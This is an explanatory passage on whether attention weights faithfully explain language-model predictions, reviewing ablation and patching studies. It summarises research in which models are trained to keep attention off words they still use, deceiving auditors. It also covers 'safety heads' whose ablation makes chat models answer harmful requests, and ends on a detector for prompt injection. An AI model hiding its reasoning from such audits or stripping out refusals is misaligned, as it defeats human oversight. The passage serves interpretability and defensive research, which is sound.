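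Depth adds another difficulty because each layer multiplies the number of paths. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) argues that methods like rollout may struggle to give clear answers in deep models with long inputs, where the influence of distant words fades and the vectors at different positions become harder to tell apart. *RIFT* (2026) scores each token by its single strongest path to the output instead of summing over all paths. On 576 prompts from four models, this outperformed rollout in every comparison. Perhaps summing over so many paths obscures the few that carry information the model uses.

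## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

Even knowing exactly what each word contributed to an attention layer's output would not show whether that contribution affected the model's prediction. People who use weights as explanations often assume that it did. For example, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, built a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case from its facts. They explain a prediction by selecting the sentences with the largest weights, which they call "most responsible" for it.

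The reasoning behind such an explanation goes like this:

1. When the model made this prediction, a certain word or sentence received a high attention weight.
2. Whatever receives a high weight matters more to the prediction than what receives a low one.
3. Therefore, that word or sentence was a reason for the prediction.

Anyone with access to the model can check step 1. Researchers have argued about step 2 since 2019, partly because they want different things from an explanation.

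### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of a prediction is a claim about what led the model to make it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately represent how the model reached its output. If a model labels a film review negative only because the review is short, an explanation that highlights the word *waste* would be plausible but not faithful.

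A plausible explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would trust the model more when it was right, even though the highlighted text had nothing to do with the predictions.

Human ratings can't establish faithfulness either, because the raters don't know how the model reached its output. Researchers instead have to change something and see how the model responds. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds this into a definition with two conditions. The importance scores in an explanation must predict the effects of a set of interventions within some tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for the states the interventions put it in. Without the second condition,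 a large effect might only mean that the model responds badly to states it wasn't trained to handle.

### Jain and Wallace's case against attention

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and very different weights should have led to a different prediction. They found that neither condition held consistently.

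Jain and Wallace trained models to classify film reviews, news, tweets and hospital records, to answer questions, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of these models were recurrent networks called LSTMs. The network reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

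"Attention is not Explanation" compares attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The first is the gradient, which shows how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in the word while the attention weights stay fixed. The second is the change in the prediction when the word is deleted. The paper compares the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

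On long film reviews, $\tau$ between weights and gradients averaged 0.37, so the two rankings agreed on about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Across all the tasks, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for deletion. Agreement was much higher when Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple network that processes each word separately, with averages for gradients ranging from 0.48 to 0.84.

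A long text contains many irrelevant words, and their arbitrary ranking could lower $\tau$ even if the weights and gradients agreed on the words that matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this problem but reply that gradients and deletion usually agreed with each other much better than either did with the weights, although the same noise should affect that comparison too. They also warn that neither gradients nor deletion gives the ground truth about which words matter.

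To test whether different attention weights would change a prediction, Jain and Wallace kept everything else in a trained model fixed and changed only the weights. In one negative review, the model gave a large weight to *waste* and put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights among the words typically changed that probability by only 0.006. Jain and Wallace then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. One such set emphasized *was* instead of *waste*, and the probability was still 0.01. They argue that *waste* and *was* can't both be responsible for the prediction.

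They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The clearest exception was hospital records that the model classified as showing diabetes, where changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in those records are decisive.

Some algebra shows why alternatives are so easy to find. Let $h_t$ be the vector for word $t$, $\alpha_t$ its weight, and $\theta$ the vector that the final layer uses to compute its score:

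$$\theta\cdot\sum_t\alpha_t h_t=\sum_t\alpha_t s_t,\qquad s_t=\theta\cdot h_t$$

Each word therefore has a fixed score $s_t$, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of these scores. If three words have scores of −6, −3 and 0, weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give an average of −3, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0. Both sets of weights give a probability of about 5% that the review is positive, although no word has a nonzero weight in both. An LSTM makes it even easier for different weights to produce the same prediction, because each vector can contain information from the whole text. If all three words had a score of −3, no choice of weights would change the prediction.

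### Removing what the weights single out

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether an attention weight indicates the importance of the vector it multiplies. This is a less demanding claim than saying it indicates the importance of a word in the original text. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran the final layer again.

The rescaling redistributes the missing vector's weight among the others. In the worked example with *not very good*, removing *not* in this way raises the weights on *very* and *good* to 0.73 and 0.27 and changes the mix from (0.85, 0.42) to (0.54, 1.27). Setting the value vector at *not* to zero gave (0.18, 0.42) instead. Serrano and Smith rescaled the weights so that the mix wouldn't shrink in a way that never occurred in training.

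Their main models gave each sentence of a document a weight and then assigned the document to one of five or ten classes. Removing the sentence with the highest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random sentence did. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. In another 8% to 12%, removing the top sentence changed the class and removing the random one didn't. The reverse was much rarer.

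The top sentence may have mattered even though removing it didn't change the class in most documents. If three sentences in a question are about football, any one of them may be enough for the model to predict "sports", so removing one wouldn't change the prediction. Serrano and Smith therefore also removed vectors in order of weight until the class changed, and compared this with other orders. With a good ranking, the class should change after few removals.

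Ranking by weight usually did better than a random order but often worse than ranking by gradient. The test covered 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences before the attention layer. In ten of them, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the weight ranking for more than half of the documents. In models without this mixing, ranking by weight did about as well as ranking by gradient, or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's results with separately processed words and suggests that much of the problem with using weights as explanations arises before the attention layer.

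These tests mostly concern the agreement premise. They show that attention weights are informative about importance but often don't identify the smallest set of vectors that the decision depends on.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the evidence of weak agreement convincing but objected to the counterfactual experiments. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. In a real model, the attention weights come from parameters trained together with the rest of the model.

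They also argued that the weights are meant to provide "an explanation; not the explanation". Another set of weights that gives the same prediction doesn't make the original set false or meaningless. Suppose a commuter drives to work through a tunnel and arrives at nine, but would also have arrived at nine by the bridge. It is still true that she took the tunnel, but that doesn't explain why she arrived at nine and not later. In the same way, the original weights can correctly describe how the model combined its vectors without explaining why it classified the review as negative.

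Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. They report F1 scores, which combine how many of the positive cases a model finds with how often it is right when it predicts one:

| Test | Result | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model with equal weights on all words | F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for news articles | Whether a task is suitable for testing attention |
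| Retrain the model from different random starting points | Weights barely changed for short film reviews but changed a lot for patients without diabetes | How large a difference in weights is unusual |
| Give the weights to a simpler network | F1 on long film reviews was 0.905, against 0.863 with equal weights | Whether the weights pick out useful words |
| Train a second model to make the same predictions with different weights | Possible, but the differences were less extreme than in Jain and Wallace's search | The counterfactual premise |

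The equal-weights test shows that some of Jain and Wallace's tasks were poor choices for this debate. If a model does just as well without learned weights, changing them should have little effect. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news tasks for this reason.

"Attention is not not Explanation" finds its best evidence in favor of attention in a test with a simpler network. This network sees each word separately, so it can't rely on information that an LSTM has moved between words. It performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. With weights from a second model, trained to weight words differently, its F1 on long film reviews fell to 0.700, well below its score with equal weights. Ordinary attention weights therefore tend to pick out words that are informative about the answer.

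But this doesn't establish faithfulness. A list of emotional words compiled by film critics might also help the simpler network, even though it would contain no information about how the LSTM made its predictions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's attempt to train a second model supports Jain and Wallace more than the title of their reply suggests. Both papers use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much two sets of weights differ. It is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's appendix, one model for long film reviews reached an average divergence of 0.615 with an F1 of 0.905, about the same as the original model's. Another reached 0.691, nearly the maximum, with an F1 of 0.888, still slightly better than the model with equal weights. On the diabetes task, however, F1 had dropped to 0.690 by the time the divergence reached 0.646.

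Such a pair of models shows that the predictions don't determine the attention weights, but not that either model's weights misrepresent how that model reasons. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, using the pair to argue that attention weights don't explain predictions assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This seems false in general, since two people can reach the same total when one adds a column of numbers from the top and the other from the bottom. The two models might also reason differently, and each set of weights might be faithful to the model that produced it.

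Training also affects how much a model depends on its attention weights. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports that scrambling these weights in an ordinary model lowered its score on a newsgroup task by 14.1 points. When the researchers changed the training so that each word's vector stayed closer to the word itself, scrambling lowered the score by 66.0 points, and it became harder to find very different weights that preserved the predictions.

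### Models that hide what they use

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) chose tasks where they already knew certain words mattered, to avoid comparing two unknown ways of reasoning. They then trained models to do the tasks while keeping attention weight off those words.

In one task, the model had to identify a person's gender from a biography, and the correct label depended only on the pronouns. BERT got 72.8% right without the pronouns and 100% with them. In the ordinary model, the pronouns received 80.8% of the relevant attention weight, averaged over heads. After the altered training, they received less than 0.001%, but the model still got 99.9% right, so it must have been using them.

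The simpler models did this in different ways. An LSTM could pass information from a pronoun to neighboring words before the attention layer. When Pruthi and colleagues set the weights on the pronouns to exactly zero, it still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly. A model that couldn't pass information between words made the pronouns' vectors longer, which offset their tiny weights, and its accuracy fell to about 50% at zero weight.

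The method also worked on translation, where weights were originally supposed to show which words correspond. The share of weight on the matching source words fell from 20.6% to 7.0%, while the BLEU score only fell from 24.4 to 23.7. The loss was larger on one sentiment task, where an LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%, although BERT's barely fell.

Pruthi and colleagues then showed people explanations from models that classified biographies as belonging to physicians or surgeons. The models were about 96% accurate and relied partly on gender. Participants judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when the highlights were based on an ordinary model's attention weights, and none when they were based on the manipulated weights. Participants also rated, from 1 to 4, how well the highlights captured the real factors behind the predictions. The manipulated model scored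 2.67 and the ordinary one 3.00. With only three participants, the exact numbers mean little, but the manipulated explanations were clearly plausible and unfaithful.

This experiment tests the reverse inference, that a word with a low weight was not a reason for the prediction. The inference fails badly when someone has trained a model to defeat it. The result doesn't show that ordinary models hide information this way, but an auditor who sees only the weights can't tell whether a model was trained to do so.

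### What carries over to transformers

Most of these studies used classifiers, many of them recurrent, with one attention layer and one weight per word or sentence. A transformer language model has hundreds of heads in many layers, so it has no single weight for a word. The 2019 figures don't measure how faithful any particular head's weights are.

The type of output matters too. A film-review classifier produces one number, and many different weightings of the 179 words in a typical review can produce the same number. A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and keeping all of those probabilities the same is harder. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method for training models with very different weights but the same predictions didn't work for question answering or for judging whether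 one sentence follows from another. The counterfactual results may therefore be partly specific to classification.

Weak agreement is more likely to carry over, because it seems to come from mixing words before the weights apply, and this happens in every transformer layer after the first.

Three experiments from 2026 compare weights with causal effects in transformers. The most direct is by Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model keep track of earlier text. They therefore added a constant $\delta$ to the score of each of these tokens before the softmax, in every head and layer:

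$$A'_{ij}=\text{softmax}_j\left(\text{score}_{ij}+\delta f_j\right)$$

where $f_j$ is 1 for these tokens and 0 for all others. With $\delta=2$, the weight on them rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B, a model from Meta, and by 24% in a Llama model with about a billion parameters.

This did not significantly improve GPT-2 or the smaller Llama model. A larger Llama model seemed to get worse, by up to 5.0 percentage points. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through the information in their vectors, not through the amount of attention they receive.

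They acknowledge that they ran the Llama models with only two random seeds and confirmed the increase in weight only at a distance of five tokens, although many of the results concern distances of 40 to 90. They also note that giving every head the same push might have helped some heads and disrupted others.

The increase is also oddly small. Adding a bias of 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, so tokens that held 30% of a row's weight should end up with 76%. It is unclear what got better or worse, because the paper's only formal definition of "degradation" is the fall in attention weight with distance.

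Dangal and Shakya also compared how well models could pick out the right fact among similar ones. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded 84.0% of the time and the smaller Llama model 58.5%. By that distance, average attention weight had fallen by 82% in OPT-1.3B and by 90% in the Llama model. The model that kept more weight on distant tokens also did better, so the result seems to fit what the attention weights would predict, although Dangal and Shakya say it contradicts that prediction.

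### An influential number with a low weight

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) compares attention weights with effects on the prediction, one input at a time. It studies a small transformer that classifies elliptic curves, a type of cubic equation, by their rank. Curves of rank 0 have finitely many rational solutions, and curves of rank 1 have infinitely many. The input is a list of 128 numbers, $a_1$ to $a_{128}$, computed from the curve. The numbers at prime positions determine all the others, so a model could in principle use only those.

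Konda trained 50 such models, and all of them gave more weight to prime positions on average. To measure causal effects in a representative model, Konda ran it on a rank-1 curve and replaced the vector at one position with the vector from a rank-0 curve. An effect of 0 means that the output stayed the same, and an effect of 1 means that it moved all the way to the output for the rank-0 curve. These are averages over 200 pairs of curves:

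| Position | Attention weight in one head | Effect of replacing its vector |
|---|---|---|
| $a_{31}$ | Below 0.01 | 0.034 |
| $a_{13}$ | 0.095 | 0.031 |
| $a_{19}$ | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| $a_{11}$ | 0.101 | Below 0.01 |

The most influential position had a very low weight, and the position with the highest weight had little effect. Someone using this head's weights to explain the model would have picked out $a_{11}$ and missed $a_{31}$.

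The mismatch may be less striking than it looks. The table uses weights from one of the four heads in the first layer, and another head might have given $a_{31}$ more weight. Each head's weights are spread over 129 positions, including one that the model uses to collect its answer, so the average weight is 0.008 and a weight just below 0.01 would be ordinary. No single position mattered much, since even $a_{31}$ moved the output only 3.4% of the way.

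As Konda notes, the attention weights correctly showed that prime positions matter, but not which of them matter most. Seven of the ten most influential positions were prime, although only 31 of the 128 positions are.

### Weights over layers instead of words

Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, studied a model that uses a softmax in a different place. Instead of the plain sum in a standard residual stream, each attention or feed-forward step in this model reads a weighted mix of vectors from different depths:

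$$\text{input}=w_0b_0+w_1b_1+\dots+w_nb_n$$

Here $b_0$ is the original token vector, $b_1$ to $b_{n-1}$ come from completed blocks of layers, and $b_n$ comes from the block in progress. A softmax makes the weights $w_0$ to $w_n$ sum to 1.

These weights don't connect words, but readers can likewise infer from them that a source with a high weight matters more. Javadov gave the model short lists of paired items and asked it to pick one item's partner from four options. He removed the sources from the mix one at a time, rescaled the remaining weights, and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer fell. A fall of 1 divides the probability by about 2.7.

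| Source | Weight in attention steps | Fall when removed | Weight in feed-forward steps | Fall when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original token vectors | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Latest completed block of layers | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

In the feed-forward steps, the original token vectors had less than half the weight of the current block but about five times the effect. The latest completed block had some weight in both kinds of step but almost no effect in either.

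Part of this gap may come from averaging. The weights in the table are averages over the whole model, but nearly all of the effect of the token vectors came from the first third of the layers. If the token vectors had a high weight in those layers, the two measures would agree better there. Javadov also notes that a source can seem unimportant because other sources supply the information it carried. The results come from one trained model, which was right 54% of the time on an artificial task where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

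For a second model in the same study, Javadov loaded a standard transformer into the new design with a fixed rule for the weights, so they were the same for every input. The current block received 84% of the weight, and removing it did a lot of harm. The weights matched the causal effects quite well, but they gave no information beyond the rule written into the code.

### The inference that survives

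A direct comparison with chance shows how much of the original inference is left. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested seven language models on four classification tasks. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest importance scores, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the prediction remained:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{s_{\text{kept}}-s_{\text{empty}}}{s_{\text{full}}-s_{\text{empty}}}$$

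Here $s$ is the model's score for its original answer when given only the kept tokens, no text, or the full text. In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model gives *a gorgeous witty seductive movie* a score of 0.78 for "positive", keeping only *gorgeous* and *seductive* gives 0.72, and an empty review gives 0.50. Those two words therefore retain (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the prediction. Basu and Chakraborty then compared the kept tokens with 50 random sets of the same size.

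With deletion, tokens chosen by attention outperformed the random sets more than half the time in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and task. In 16 of them, they did so more than 60% of the time, which is Basu and Chakraborty's standard for calling an explanation faithful. Tokens chosen by gradients did worse than random ones more often than they did better in 14 of the 28 combinations. Gradients were one of Jain and Wallace's two measures of importance, so weak agreement with gradients may be weaker evidence against attention as an explanation in these models than it seemed in 2019.

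The results also depended on the test. For one Llama model judging whether one sentence follows from another, tokens chosen by attention won 86.4% of the time when the researchers deleted the other tokens, but only 42.6% when they replaced them with words from other texts. Switching between deletion and replacement changed the conclusion in 5 of the 28 combinations. On the same task, the researchers found no link in any of the three models they tested between how faithful an explanation was and how well it matched the words people had marked as important.

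Jacovi and Goldberg proposed judging faithfulness by degree, for a particular model and kind of input, because no simplified explanation will be faithful everywhere. On that approach, a weaker version of step 2 of the original inference holds. In many models and tasks, words with high weights are more likely than randomly chosen words to affect the prediction. If a model gives *waste* a high weight in a negative review, *waste* is a sensible word to test first, but the result of that test is needed before calling it a reason for the prediction. A low weight on *she* does not show that the model ignored the person's gender.

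## When findings about attention support claims about what a model does

Developers usually give a chatbot a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. Suppose the system prompt tells the model to answer in French. A user asks in English when a museum opens, and the model answers in French. A developer looks at the weights and reports that "the model attended to the system prompt". That sentence could mean at least five things, each needing different evidence:

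| What the sentence might mean | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Information could pass from the prompt to the answer | The mask, and a check that the prompt was in the input |
| The prompt contributed to what a head wrote | The head's weights and value vectors |
| The answer depended on the prompt | Another run with a changed prompt |
| A head has the role of passing on such instructions | Many texts, and interventions on the head |
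| The model considered the prompt | An agreed test of what considering would change |

The claims get harder to establish from top to bottom, but a harder claim doesn't always imply the easier ones. We can know that an answer depends on the prompt without knowing which head carried the information, and a head can have a general role without affecting this particular answer.

### One sentence, five claims

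The system prompt comes first, so the causal mask lets every later position draw on it. This is equally true when the model disobeys and answers in English. The claim fails if a long conversation exceeds the model's input limit and the software cuts off the beginning. The system prompt can then affect the next answer only through earlier replies that it shaped.

To show that the system prompt contributed, the developer might add up one head's attention weights on the prompt's tokens and get 0.8. But the system prompt often includes the text's first token, which is the usual attention sink. If the sink's weight is 0.71, only 0.09 is left for the instructions, and an unrelated system prompt, such as one about gardening, might produce a similar total. The developer therefore has to exclude the sink and take into account the value vectors of the other tokens.

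Whether the answer depended on the prompt is a question about what happens when the prompt changes. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, measure the influence of a piece of text $s$ by removing it from the input $X$ and seeing how much less likely the response $Y$ becomes:

$$\text{influence}(s)=\log p(Y\mid X)-\log p(Y\mid X\text{ without }s)$$

If the French answer has a probability of 0.6 with the instruction and 0.003 without it, the influence is about 5.3. The result depends on the alternative the instruction is compared with. If the user had written in French, deleting the instruction might change nothing, while replacing *French* with *German* might change the answer. Anyone who can edit the prompt and read the answers can run a rough version of either test without looking at attention.

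A claim about a head's role has to hold for other instructions and conversations. A head that draws on the system prompt might respond to instructions, to anything near the start of the text, or to names of languages. The developer could move the instruction into the user's message, or put a poem in the system prompt, and see which change shifts the head's attention weights. They would then have to show that the head's output causes the model to follow the instruction.

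"Considered" is harder to test because it suggests that the model took the instruction into account along with other things. One possible test uses a system prompt that says to answer in French unless the user asks for another language. The answer should then vary with both the instruction and the user's request. Passing this test would justify saying that the model combines the two, but not that it deliberates as a person does.

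"Ignored" can also mislead, because people use it whenever a model disobeys. Suppose the system prompt asks for French but the user insists on English, and the model gives a French answer a probability of 0.3 with the system prompt and 0.01 without it. The model will usually answer in English, but the instruction clearly affected it. Something else outweighed the instruction, and that problem needs a different fix than an instruction that had no effect.

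### Removing a head

To find out whether a particular head carried the instruction, a researcher has to intervene on it. The simplest method is ablation, which replaces the head's output, but the result depends on the replacement. Suppose a head writes (5, 1) when the instruction asks for French and (5, −1) when it asks for German. Only the second number depends on the language, but later layers have adapted during training to the constant 5. Replacing the output with (0, 0) removes both, so the model might break for reasons unrelated to language. Replacing it with the head's average, (5, 0), removes only the information about the language. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes averages as slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a model.

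Even a large effect doesn't show what the head does, because the head might matter to the French answer by supplying something that every answer needs.

A small effect is just as easy to misread, because other heads may compensate. In GPT-2 small, for example, three heads called name movers copy *Mary* in the sentence about Mary and John. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the score for the right name is normally 2.57 higher than the score for the other name. Removing all three name movers changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

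McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation in this task to the two heads that suppress names, rather than to backup heads. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the score for *Mary* and a suppressing head responds by subtracting 1, for a total of 2. When the name mover is ablated, the suppressing head has less to respond to. If it stops subtracting entirely, the total is 0 instead of −1, so the ablation lowers the total by only 2, although the name mover was contributing 3.

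Compensation also occurs outside this task. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might be expected to encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports compensation for individual heads on ordinary text, across model sizes and families. This compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite about 70%, which would leave about 30% of a head's effect visible.

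Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed. Heads whose effect grows are likely backups. This method ranks a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

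Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of single heads in an intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from a head that does nothing. Their method requires knowing which heads to remove first. If removing a suspected head leaves the museum answer in French, that head may still have carried the instruction in the undamaged model.

### Swapping in activations from another text

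Patching is a more precise intervention. It replaces an activation, meaning some vector inside the model, with the one the model produced on a different text. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with three runs:

1. Run the model on *The Eiffel Tower is in*, which it completes with *Paris*, and save its activations.
2. Run it on *The Colosseum is in*, which it completes with *Rome*.
3. Run the Colosseum text again, but put in one activation saved from the Eiffel Tower run.

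If the output moves toward *Paris*, that activation was enough to shift the answer in this context. A researcher repeats the third run at different layers and positions to find which activations have this effect.

The choice of the other text determines what the experiment can find, because patching can't find a part of the model that does the same thing on both texts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from a sentence about the Louvre finds the parts that deal with the landmark. Patching from the Italian *Il Colosseo è dentro* finds the parts that register the language. Comparing *in the city of* with *in the country of* finds the parts that select which fact to recall.

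The result of patching also depends on its direction. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes *Nobel Peace* with *Prize*. A head copies information about *Nobel* to the position of *Peace*, and a neuron responds when both words are present. If the model is running on two random words, replacing the neuron's output with its output from *Nobel Peace* restores *Prize*. Replacing only the head's output doesn't, because *Peace* is still missing. If the model is running on *Nobel Peace*, replacing the output of either the head or the neuron with one from a random text stops the model from predicting *Prize*.

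Patching only the head in the Nobel example changes nothing, even though that head carries exactly the relevant information. An unchanged output therefore doesn't show that the relevant information was elsewhere, contrary to *PatchLens*. Backup heads can also produce null results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, disrupting one has no effect, but restoring either one in a disrupted run brings the answer back.

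A researcher could run the model on the museum question with "answer in German" and copy one head's output into the French run. If the first word of the answer shifts toward German, the head's output carries information about which language to use. This test would miss heads that detect a language instruction but don't identify the language, because both prompts contain such an instruction.

The choice of measurement can change the result too. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a word's score may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They prefer to measure the gap between the scores for the right and wrong answers. This can also mislead, since a patch that merely damages the model may lower the wrong answer's score and look like an improvement. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) finds that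 such choices can lead to different conclusions, and gives tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting a text make the model behave abnormally. Even a careful patching result holds only for the kind of text the researcher tested.

### Heads named after mental functions

In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) assigned attention heads to eight cognitive functions. GPT-4o broke reasoning problems into smaller questions and labeled each with one function, such as retrieval (finding something in the text) or recall (remembering a fact). After people checked the questions and labels, 3,402 questions remained. Ma and colleagues then trained a classifier to identify each question's function from the heads' outputs. They called the heads it relied on most for each function that function's "cognitive heads".

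So far, this shows only that a head's output differs between kinds of question. It might differ because retrieval questions use different words from recall questions. Ma and colleagues therefore suppressed the heads and compared the damage with that from suppressing the same number of random heads:

| Model | Heads suppressed | Accuracy on retrieval | Accuracy on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 84.7% | 83.8% |
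| Llama-3.1-8B | "Retrieval" | 8.2% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | "Recall" | 75.3% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 75.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | "Retrieval" | 38.2% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | "Recall" | 71.2% | 30.3% |

"Accuracy" here is the share of answers that stayed close to the model's original answer. In Qwen, the labels fit well, since each set of heads mainly affected its own function. In Llama, suppressing the "retrieval" heads lowered accuracy on recall slightly more than suppressing the "recall" heads did. (Another measure of similarity put the "recall" heads ahead.)

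Suppressing the retrieval heads in Llama also reduced accuracy to zero on later steps involving math, inference, logic and decisions. Ma and colleagues see this as a hierarchy like the one in human thought, with basic functions supporting advanced ones. A simpler explanation is that these heads move information from earlier text, and a model can't answer any question without using information from the question.

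On math problems, strengthening attention heads gave little support for their labels. When Ma and colleagues strengthened the "math" heads in Llama-3.1-8B, its score on 100 problems rose from 82% to 84%. Strengthening the "semantic understanding" heads raised it by the same amount. They acknowledge that they assumed each head has one function, when it may have several.

The psychological label implies more than the experiments measured. The description "the 139 heads whose outputs best identify inference questions" doesn't imply that the heads perform inference, or do it as people do. Nam and colleagues use more cautious labels, such as "facilitating" and "interfering", which refer only to a head's effect on a task. They also found separate groups of heads for following instructions and for learning from examples, and could suppress one ability without disrupting the other. This selective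 effect is better evidence for a functional label than classifier results are.

### Heads named after safety

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, looked for heads that make a model refuse harmful requests. They ranked heads by how much ablating each one changed the model's predictions for such a request. In Llama-2-7b-chat, ablating the top-ranked head raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna-7b, the share rose from 27% to 55%.

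This is strong evidence that refusals in these models depend on a few heads working normally. It is weaker evidence that the heads' role is safety, partly because the result depends on the kind of ablation. One kind makes a head draw equally on every position, and the other nearly silences the head. The two kinds identified largely different heads in Llama-2-7b-chat. When Zhou and colleagues selected heads using a whole set of requests, equalizing the attention weights raised the share of harmful answers by 58 to 72 percentage points, while silencing heads changed it by at most 3 points. Silencing had a larger average effect, 22 to 30 points, when they selected heads separately for each request.

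Zhou and colleagues suggest that silencing heads does little because the model's spare capacity can make up for the loss. But a head with equalized weights still writes an unusual mixture into the residual stream, and that mixture may be what disrupts refusals. Silencing the same heads that matter when their weights are equalized would help test this. If the model still refused, the mixture would be a likely cause of the disruption, although the model could also be compensating for the silenced heads.

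In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues put the attention parameters from before safety training back into the trained model, and it still refused harmful requests about as well as before. Whatever the attention layers contribute to refusals, they apparently learned it during ordinary pretraining. The "safety heads" may do something general, such as registering what a request is about, which other parts of the model later learned to turn into a refusal. In that case, the heads would be necessary for refusals without being specific to safety.

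Zhou and colleagues argue that the heads are primarily responsible for safety because ablating them barely lowered scores on five standard question-answering and reasoning tests. The scores show that the damage is selective, but none of the tests measures whether the model can recognize a harmful request. If an ablated model could still label a request harmful while answering it, the heads would seem to matter for refusing, whereas if it could no longer label the request correctly, they would seem to matter for recognizing harm.

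### Weights as predictors

Some practical tools rely on weights without needing to know any head's role. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use them to predict what would happen if someone removed part of a text:

$$\text{predicted influence of }s=\sum_h\theta_h\,a_h(s)$$

Here $a_h(s)$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to $s$, averaged over the response, and $\theta_h$ measures how far to trust that head. The values of $\theta_h$ come from 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 examples.

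In one example, Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered a question about a football player's shortest field goal. One head gave high weights to *27*, *21* and *25*, the distances in the model's answer. Other heads gave more weight to unrelated words, and the average over all heads was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token.

With the learned values of $\theta_h$, the weights predicted influence about as well as methods that need dozens of new ablations for every text. The calculation took less than half the time of a single run of the model. This is the best evidence here that attention weights carry useful information about what an output depends on. But ablations were needed to find out which heads to trust. A head can also have a high $\theta_h$ because it reliably puts weight on relevant text, even if its output has no effect.

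The calibration may not carry over to other situations. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar method to models that reason about images, but fits it only to cases where the model answered correctly. People often want an explanation because a model got something wrong, and the relation between attention weights and influence may differ in those cases.

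*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses attention weights to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. Before the agent takes a risky action, AgentWatcher averages, over all heads and layers, the weights from the action's tokens to the earlier text. It selects the three short stretches with the highest averages and adds some surrounding text. A second language model then checks these excerpts for an attack.

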